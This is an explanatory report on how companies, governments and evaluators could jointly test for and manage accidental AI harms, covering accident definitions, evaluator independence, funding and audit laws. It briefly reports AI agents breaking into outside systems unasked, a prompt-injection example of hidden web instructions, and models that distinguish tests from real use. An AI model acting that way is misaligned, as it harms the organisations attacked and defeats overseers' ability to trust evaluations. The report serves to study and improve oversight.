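# Shared evaluation and joint management of accidental AI harms by companies and governments

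## What an AI accident is and why no single party can assess it alone

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer, operator or user intending it. Examples include a welfare formula that miscalculates a disabled person's care and a coding assistant that erases a company's code. The knowledge that could prevent such harm is scattered among the companies that build AI systems, the organisations that use them, outside testers, governments and the people who get hurt. Shared evaluation means testing AI systems with common methods or pooling the results. Under joint management, companies and governments also decide together how to respond to the results, and investigate together when something goes wrong. Neither is routine yet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, AI risk management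 remains largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to require parts of it.

### Accidents, misuse and structural harm

By 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out structural harm, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent reading this helped cause the First World War, although the trains worked as designed. AI could cause similar harm if better surveillance made a country fear for its nuclear forces and strike early in a crisis.

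With an accident, by contrast, an investigator can trace the harm to the behaviour of a particular system. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) applied that test to more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms. She found three ways in which AI does unintended harm: the system fails, the people supervising it fail, or a working system is used in the wrong setting. Amazon's search engine, for instance, promoted popular books and so, without malfunctioning, ranked books with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones. The definition of an accident therefore has to depend on whether anyone intended the harm, because a definition that covered only unintended behaviour by the machine would miss such cases.

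An everyday example is an Arkansas state programme that provides home care for people with disabilities. The state introduced an algorithm that used answers to a health questionnaire to set each person's care hours, and many people whose needs had not changed lost a large part of their help. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it got the hours wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Beneficiaries complained, but as Hoffmann recounts, neither the agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

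AI agents, systems that take actions such as running programs or sending messages with little human oversight, cause harm faster. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent harms a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An agent that deletes files by mistake does the damage immediately, whereas the wrong number in Arkansas passed through an office where somebody could have questioned it.

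If the company had restored everything from a backup at no cost, the deletion would have been a near miss, an unintended event that could have caused harm but did not. The broader term "incident" covers any event that caused harm or nearly did, including accidents, misuse and near misses. However, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the record of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, lists disputes over near misses, deliberate misuse, and diffuse harms such as job losses. These disputes matter because a reporting duty that leaves out near misses also leaves out the warnings that come without harm.

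### Where the categories run together

An Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show how an apparently technical accident can have structural causes. The death was still an accident because nobody intended it, but a test of the vision software alone would have missed the decision to switch off the brake.

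The Uber engineers' conduct also raises the question of negligence. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with carelessness and reckless disregard between unforeseeable and deliberate harm. She counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless evidence suggests otherwise, because outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decision. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed negligent harm between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage is more workable for a joint scheme because investigators can call an event an accident before anyone has settled who was at fault.

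AI agents can also make it hard to tell accidents from misuse. Suppose an agent breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did to the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If no person wanted the break-in, it is an accident, even though a human who took the same steps would probably have committed a crime. If instead the agent was following instructions that an outsider had hidden in a web page, a trick that security researchers call prompt injection, the break-in is misuse. The victim sees the same intrusion in both cases. Telling them apart requires the agent's instructions and the log of its steps, which the developer or the operator holds.

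### From evaluation to risk management

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does under given conditions. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, based on evaluations and other evidence. Risk management is the cycle of finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks, and it includes settling who decides what.

For the Arkansas algorithm, evaluation, risk assessment and management would have been separate steps. An evaluator could have run the algorithm on questionnaires from patients whose needs a nurse had already judged, and compared its hours of help with the nurse's. If the test had shown a gap for patients with cerebral palsy, judging the risk would still have required knowing how many beneficiaries have the condition and what happens to a person who loses a morning's help. The software contains neither fact.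 To manage the risk, an official with the necessary authority would have had to delay the launch or have nurses review every cut, and then check whether the errors stopped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. In one study it cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can now also distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

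Part of the gap comes from what the tests measure. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, the tasks it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, the ways it tends to behave. For example, a model may be capable of explaining how to build a biological weapon but refuse to do so.

The risk of misuse depends largely on a system's capabilities, because the user supplies the intent. In an accident nobody intends the harm, so the risk depends on what the system does unasked, under pressure, or when its instructions are vague. Capability still limits which accidents are possible, since an agent with no hacking skill cannot break into anything by mistake.

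Testing for a tendency takes a different design. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a task and two sets of tools that could complete it, one acceptable and one harmful. The harmful tools only simulate a dangerous capability, so the agent needs no real skill to use them and the test measures only which tools it chooses. If the agent has not finished the task, the testers send messages that increase the pressure and watch whether it switches to the harmful tools.

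Propensities are also harder to score than abilities. In the usual statistical model of ability, a system with more of the ability is more likely to succeed, but an agent can fail by having either too much or too little of a propensity. For example, it may gamble if it has too little aversion to risk and never act if it has too much. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore introduces a model for propensities that contains a standard ability model as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on it. Testers use instructions to shift a system along a scale from −3 to +3, then score its answers against an interval set for each task, from *b*<sub>l</sub> to *b*<sub>u</sub>, to estimate the system's own position, θ. In the earlier paper's experiments, systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in performance because their propensities differed.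 The four traits tested there, including introversion and a preference for red or blue, have little in common with accidents such as deleting a database, so the work so far supports the measuring method more than any forecast of accidents.

Propensity also depends as much on the setting as on the model. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation whose agents deal only with its own other agents can simulate them with full knowledge of their design. Once they meet another organisation's agents, it has to guess how those agents will behave or arrange a joint test in a sealed environment. In an open environment such as the internet, old results become outdated, and the evaluator has to rely on capability instead. This supports shared testing, because some of the conditions that produce accidents exist only where two organisations' systems interact.

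### Who holds which evidence

| Party | What it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: a company that trains an AI model | Training data, internal test results and logs, unreleased models | How customers' staff use the system, and what happens afterwards |
| Deployer: an organisation, public or private, that puts an AI system to use | Conditions of use, local changes to the system, errors in daily work | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether other deployers have the same fault |
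| Third-party evaluator: an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices | An independent method, comparisons between developers | Whatever the developer keeps closed |
| Government | Classified knowledge of threats, legal powers | Most of what happens inside a developer, unless a law or a testing agreement opens it |
| Affected people | Harms that no log records | Which system caused the harm, and how |

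Developers and deployers each lack information the other has, as The Future Society points out, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop either from seeing the other's data. After an accident, each can plausibly say that the fault began elsewhere. To close these gaps, a regulator needs staff who can interpret what a developer discloses, as well as legal powers. Patients and customers can also help identify accidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which care providers' reports most often identified new incidents, but reports from patients and their families also helped.

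Rare faults are another reason to pool evidence, because a single user may see too few cases to recognize a pattern. In a hypothetical example, a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses, and 100 hospitals each use it 5,000 times. About 60 of the hospitals would see no mistakes, and most of the rest would see exactly one, which they might well put down to bad luck. Together, the hospitals would have about 50 cases. A small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in every application built on it.

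### Whether accidents are inevitable

The best-known argument that some accidents will get past any precaution comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident in any system that has both tight coupling and complex interaction. Tight coupling means that one step triggers the next with little slack in which to intervene, and complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) stresses that in these accidents, unlike in component failures, the operators cannot understand the events that lead to the accident. AI makes a system harder to understand, so on this theory it should make such accidents more common.

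According to Perrow's theory, an organisation also cannot fully provide both kinds of control that a complex, tightly coupled system needs. Tight coupling requires central command and rehearsed responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators responded with fieldwork on nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid. These operations were hazardous but seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected, and the researchers looked for habits that might explain why. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies their findings to AI. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs a dangerous technology at full capacity with very few accidents.

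The two camps disagree less than they appear to. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, Perrow himself attributed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to serious managerial failures, and did not regard them as inevitable. The high-reliability studies apply imperfectly to AI. An aircraft carrier has one chain of command and a crew that trains together, whereas an AI product's developer, deployer and users may never meet, and the underlying model can change within months. Neither theory provides an accident rate for AI. If Perrow is right, testing before release will never be enough, and investigating accidents matters more. If his critics are right, organisations can avoid most accidents by learning from near misses, but in AI those are scattered across several companies.

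### An early proposal and the tasks it left

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early call for shared work on the problem. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, gave US policymakers four recommendations:

- Share information about accidents and near misses, for example through a government repository modelled on the one for aviation. To draw companies in, the government could protect commercial secrets, set common reporting standards or make some disclosures compulsory.
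- Fund research on AI safety.
- Develop standards and testing capacity, including a National AI Testbed with standard data, code and environments for stress-testing public and private systems.
- Work across borders, possibly even with China, which faces the same accident risks.

Arnold and Toner proposed the testbed as shared equipment, but did not work out what access testers would need to a company's model or what should follow from a bad result. Their information-sharing proposal has made slow progress. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, reviewed eight years of work on it in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He concluded that the network of companies and governments he had hoped would share incident data had not formed. He wrote that companies are among the parties best placed to record what went wrong, but that a written record of harm can be used against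 them in court.

A joint scheme therefore involves several practical tasks, which its organisers meet roughly in this order. They choose partners, knowing that a company brings access but also has a stake in the result. The partners design a test whose results are comparable across laboratories, agree on what evaluators may see and publish, and keep the test itself from causing an accident. Developers and governments then have to share results despite trade secrets, liability and classification, a problem on which aviation, nuclear power and medicine have decades of experience. Somebody must have the authority and the duty to act on a bad result. Since some accidents will happen anyway, the partners also need a way to report incidents, investigate them together and use what they learn in the next round of tests.

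## Choosing the partners: expertise, company involvement and independence

An assessment team can find only the hazards that one of its members knows how to look for, so the organisers of a joint scheme first decide what knowledge they need. They then have to decide how much to involve the companies that build and sell the system, which have a stake in the result.

### What each discipline finds

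A hypothetical hospital wants an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how soon they need treatment. The assistant, a language model, reads the nurse's notes, the patient's pulse and blood pressure, and any letter from a family doctor, and suggests an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). A nurse accepts or changes the suggestion.

A machine-learning specialist would start with the data. Suppose the developer trained the model on old hospital records to predict which patients would become seriously ill. In those records, people who arrived with chest pain often did well because staff treated them at once. The model could therefore learn to read chest pain as a sign of low risk. Testing it on more records from the same hospital would not expose the error, since those records have the same distortion.

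Security engineers look for inputs that make a system behave in ways its designers did not plan. They usually have an attacker in mind, but the same weaknesses can cause accidents. A family doctor might write to ask the hospital to disregard an urgent referral, meaning one from last month, and the assistant might treat the sentence as an instruction and lower the urgency of today's referral. A tester who had never studied prompt injection would probably not think to check whether an honest letter could cause this error.

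A statistician would ask how much a test without dangerous errors proves. If a test on *n* patients produces none, the true error rate *p* could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as the value at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*. After 3,000 patients without an error, the hospital can be fairly sure that the overall rate is below 0.1%. But if only 60 of them were people over 80 having a heart attack, the error rate in that group could still be as high as about 5%. A hospital that sees 200 such patients a year could misjudge up to about ten of them.

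Safety engineers would look beyond the model to the way people and machines control one another. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death in the waiting room, and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram showing which people and machines instruct which others, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the team asks whether harm could follow if it were not given, if it were given in the wrong circumstances, too early, too late or out of order, or if it stopped too soon or lasted too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen.

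For the triage assistant, the analysis would show that the instruction to move a patient up the queue can come too late. The software recalculates urgency only when a nurse enters new measurements, and on a crowded night nobody does. A patient with internal bleeding would keep the urgency level of 4 assigned two hours earlier. Every component would have worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would not find the problem.

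Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with equipment, would watch nurses use the assistant. Tired nurses may accept almost every suggestion if it appears before they have formed their own judgement and changing it requires a typed explanation. The specialists can measure this in a simulation by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many the nurses catch. Without that count, the hospital would be relying on nurses to catch the assistant's errors without knowing how often they do.

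An emergency doctor would know that beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, can keep the pulse normal in a patient who is losing blood, so a normal pulse may mean little. Such knowledge does not carry over to other fields. For a power grid, the reviewer would need to be an engineer who knows which two lines back each other up and would object if a scheduling assistant took both out of service on the same day.

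A lawyer might find that the hospital's contract forbids it from telling other hospitals about a fault, or that the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, before most complaints arrive. Both clauses make it more likely that an accident will happen again, though they don't make the first one more likely.

Patients know what can go wrong when they describe their symptoms. Some play down their symptoms when strangers in the queue can hear, and others describe pain through a child who translates. The assistant would then receive a fluent but wrong account. Nobody working only from the records could discover this, because the records contain only what patients said.

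These hazards also combine. An 85-year-old on beta blockers who understates her pain on a crowded night is exposed to several at once. The specialists therefore need to work together on a single list of hazards, which takes longer than collecting a separate report from each.

Current AI evaluation draws on a narrower range of people. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, listed six publicly known third-party evaluators of the most capable models as of September 2023. Most of them worked on extreme dangers such as deception, hacking, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called for lawyers and auditors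 to join AI specialists in the work at an October 2024 workshop. She argued that evaluating AI is harder than testing ordinary software because AI systems are probabilistic and it is hard to identify how they cause harm. A hospital that hired one of today's specialist evaluators would get help with the model but still have to find most of the other experts itself.

### Why companies have to take part

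Without the developer's help, an evaluator can test only the product that customers see. The developer has the unreleased models, the training records and engineers who can explain them, and it has to fix whatever problems the evaluators find. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release. Developers also employ most of the people who know how to make the leading models safe, according to an article in Fortune (2026).

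The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's judgement.

A company that takes part in an evaluation can influence the result in several ways without anyone falsifying a finding. The simplest is to choose the evaluator, as Anthropic and OpenAI currently do, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company can also choose the people involved. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and select the staff they would speak to. Assessors who meet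 only selected employees may never hear from those who had doubts.

What the evaluator is asked to assess matters too. In September 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assessed whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that METR said explicitly that its summary did not cover the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and limits its developers intended. But a customer who hears only that an outside body evaluated the model could easily assume that the evaluation covered more than it did.

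Employees also need to feel free to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would make any assessment that depends on interviews less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

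Some critics think that evaluators should not work with these companies at all. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a favourite project of people worried about extinction from AI, ended up helping the companies they worry about. An outside evaluation can lend a company credibility it has not earned. But if evaluators stayed away, the developer would be the only party to examine its unreleased models, and Chowdhury's complaint that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" would fully apply.

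A scheme can reduce the danger by letting companies supply evidence but not control the judgement. A developer would provide systems, records and staff time, and would correct factual errors in a draft. It could veto individual assessors or interviewees only on grounds fixed in advance, such as a failed security check, and somebody outside the company would rule on disputes. Companies may be hard to persuade to accept these limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

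### Consortium, contracts or market

The partners could form a broad consortium. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched one to work on guidelines and methods of measurement, with more than 200 members, including developers, universities, civil-society groups and METR. A consortium can bring in statisticians and hospital staff as well as AI companies, and no single developer owns its methods. However, it is poorly suited to deciding whether one company's unreleased model is safe, because the company would have to reveal its secrets to its rivals.

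Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium with a more active role. Developers and third-party evaluators would both belong to it, and it would set priorities among evaluations, delegate them and accredit the organisations that carry them out. Part of the case for it is that it would reduce the number of agreements needed. If each of 5 developers dealt directly with each of 20 evaluators, they would need 100 agreements, whereas a central body could connect them through 25 memberships. The consortium would also address what they saw as a shortage of independent evaluators, badly distributed effort and barriers to sharing knowledge.

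Its scope would leave out many accidents, though. The proposal covers "societal-scale" risks, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues generally exclude self-driving cars and industrial control systems. They reason that if a widely used industrial control system proved dangerous, other users would abandon it before the harm reached that scale. This would only happen if users noticed the danger, and a single hospital may not notice a rare fault. A consortium for accidents would need a wider remit and members from the fields where people use AI.

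Bilateral contracts are faster. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in testing or analysing AI models. Apollo's team of six was to work inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough to study how a model develops. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

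Separate contracts also produce different terms. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for giving its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. If one assessor finds a problem that another does not, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they disagree or saw different things. A company that dislikes an assessor's report can also decline to sign another contract with that assessor.

In an accredited market, a public or professional body would decide who is qualified to audit, and developers would hire from its list. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, take the German inspection organisation TÜV as their model. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The system that grew from it now covers cars and medical devices.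 The insurance matters because an inspector who also insures a boiler loses money if a careless inspection leads to an accident. An AI evaluator that misses a fault faces no comparable loss, apart from damage to its reputation.

Supporters of a market for independent verification expect it to build up the profession. The article in Fortune argues that the proposed FRONTIER Act would make verification a field of its own and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has worked on what such auditors would offer. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), its founding framework, which Brundage published with 47 co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels so that a buyer could see how much work lay behind a certificate. They range from an audit of limited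 duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if somebody tries to deceive the auditor.

In a market for auditors, developers may shop for a lenient one. Accreditation prevents this only if the accrediting body has a standard for recognising poor work. When Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report. There are also few auditing organisations to choose from. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field has a few dozen worldwide.

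Bilateral contracts are currently the only arrangement that gives outsiders access to the leading companies, so the most useful step is to standardize them. A consortium could write common minimum terms and test methods, and accreditation could follow once there are enough agreed practices to assess applicants against. If a government set up accreditation first, it would mainly certify those already doing the work.

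### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to avoid offending it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that, besides receiving a direct fee, an assessor may rely on repeat contracts with one company, own its shares, or hope to work there later. Shares are a particular problem in AI because many qualified people come from the developers and cannot sell their holdings immediately. They cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically bias results towards what management wants, even without fraud. They also give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

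METR has dealt with this by relying on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it has not accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations, although it has to compete with them for staff. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and the investigation of AI incidents. That is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, so refusing fees need not keep an organisation small. But few other evaluators could expect to raise as much, and donors can change their minds or have interests of their own.

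Refusing companies' money does not remove every tie to them. Companies have given METR free access to models and computing, which would otherwise be expensive. In the older post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged receiving computing credits and called its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI informal pilots. It has since disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and NPR reports that some people on one evaluation project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

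An evaluator cannot pay its rent with a developer's computing credits, as it could with a fee, but its tests may stop if the developer withdraws them. A scheme could prevent this by guaranteeing a fixed amount of computing in the agreement until the final report is out. Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with one another. Excluding all of them would leave a team that could not follow the developer's explanations. It is more realistic to require disclosure and include some members from outside AI, such as an emergency doctor or a statistician, who are less likely to want a job at the company.

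To protect trade secrets, companies have discussed barring evaluators who work inside one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This could make financial dependence worse, because a small organisation might be left with one client, which is the reliance Koivula and Tlaie warn about. Applying the bar to individual staff and letting the organisation serve several developers would protect the secrets with less harm to independence.

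### The Accenture partnership and the evaluators' letter

The largest paid arrangement so far dates from 18 September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

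Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic was also in talks with METR about embedded work that METR would fund itself.

The main objection is that the two firms already do business together. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt Anthropic's model Claude, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous in offices or hospitals, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps to sell. This could affect the evaluation even if nobody at Accenture suppressed a finding, because doubtful cases require judgement and the staff know what their employer sells.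 NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the company understands how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that perspective to the evaluation. The earlier triage assistant example partly supports this, because several of the hazards lay in the hospital and not in the model. The arrangement is also non-exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers. A second evaluator without commercial ties would provide a check on Faculty's answers only if it examined the same questions.

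On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As AFP reports, the signatories set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
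- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

On a plain reading, Accenture does not meet the letter's second condition. The third allows a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. But if the developer also decides whether to renew the contract, the evaluator can still lose future income by writing a critical report. A long contract that the developer cannot end early would come closer to what the signatories want.

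METR appears to satisfy all three conditions, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The three conditions do not cover friendships, shared offices or free computing. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest, and disclosure under it could reveal some of these ties.

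Pooled funding would go further than any of these rules. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund's managers would assign evaluators to companies. An evaluator could then criticise a developer without losing its next job, as long as developers did not control the fund. Nobody has set up such a system for AI, and CNBC reported in October 2026 that it was still undecided who should pay.

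### Laws on who must be audited and who may audit

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab. AVERI endorsed the bill.

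The law will create steady demand for auditors, but it covers only part of what a joint scheme needs. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own rules or the law, and a company can pass one even if its model misjudges heart attacks in 85-year-olds. Because of the revenue threshold, the duty would not cover a small vendor that adapts a large developer's model for triage. Developers also commission the audits, so the conflicts described above remain unless other rules address them.

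In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, which helps explain why NPR could report in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation.

Two California bills addressed who may audit AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, required developers to commission an audit.

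Enrolment lets a hospital find out which auditors are operating and gives it somewhere to complain, but incompetent auditors can enrol just by filling in a form. Certification with legal protection gives developers a strong reason to take part, but if the certifying body is lenient, an injured patient may lose a case she would otherwise have won. A state that offers this protection therefore has to supervise the certifiers closely, which requires officials with much the same scarce expertise.

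Pressure for further rules grew after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called such behaviour a warning shot. At the federal level, developers have so far made only a voluntary commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator, in a White House accord of September 2026.

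### A division of duties

With this many partners, each can assume that another has done a given task. The developer may expect the hospital to test the triage assistant with real nurses, while the hospital expects the developer to have tested it already. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed addressing this by assigning each kind of evaluation to a different party. Developers would evaluate a model's capabilities, companies that build applications how people interact with it, and outside parties its wider effects on society.

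Gruetzemacher and colleagues objected that this could look like an attempt to relieve the developers of responsibility for misuse and structural harm. They wanted third-party evaluation at all three levels. Their criticism is fair, since the chest-pain error begins in training and does its damage at the triage desk, where the hospital cannot trace it. But a few dozen organisations cannot repeat every test on every product. A cheaper rule is to name one party to do each task and a different party to confirm that it was done. For the triage assistant, the division might look like this:

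| Task | Who does it | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | The hospital, with the developer, the vendor, specialists from each discipline and patients | The third-party evaluator |
| Test the model before release | The developer | The third-party evaluator, by repeating a sample of the tests |
| Test the assistant with nurses in realistic conditions | The vendor and the hospital | A human-factors specialist whom neither of them employs |
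| Select and pay the third-party evaluator | The managers of a pooled fund | A government auditor |
| Collect errors from all hospitals that use the assistant | A consortium of the hospitals | The health regulator |
| Decide whether to start, pause or stop | A named hospital executive for the assistant, a named developer executive for the underlying model | The health regulator |
| Receive complaints and answer them | The hospital | A patients' representative |

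Two of these tasks depend on the pooled fund and the consortium of users, which do not yet exist for AI in most places. Until they do, the partners' agreement has to name a temporary substitute for each. The hospital could pay the evaluator from its own budget, and the vendor could collect error reports from its customers if the regulator receives a copy. The hospital should not launch the assistant until every box in the table is filled. A partner may hire somebody else to do its work but remains responsible for the result.

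## Building a common test whose results can be compared

In autumn 2024, three government institutes gave the same AI model the same school mathematics problems and got different scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore's team measured 89.9%, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The model was Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and the problems came from GSM8K, a public set with agreed answers. The teams compared their code and the model's output and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number from the text. After they matched these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

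If the institutes had been testing different models, a length limit could have led them to rank the models wrongly. Partners in a joint scheme therefore need to agree on much more than the questions, including settings such as length limits.

### Three joint exercises

The Network links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, from nine countries and the European Union. It now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve their methods.

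| | First trial, 2024 | Multilingual test, early 2025 | Agent test, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Nine members, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, with some input from the United States | Nine members, with Singapore and the United Kingdom each leading one part |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models as agents, and two more for hacking |
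| Languages | English, plus one benchmark in 14 languages | Ten | Nine |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |

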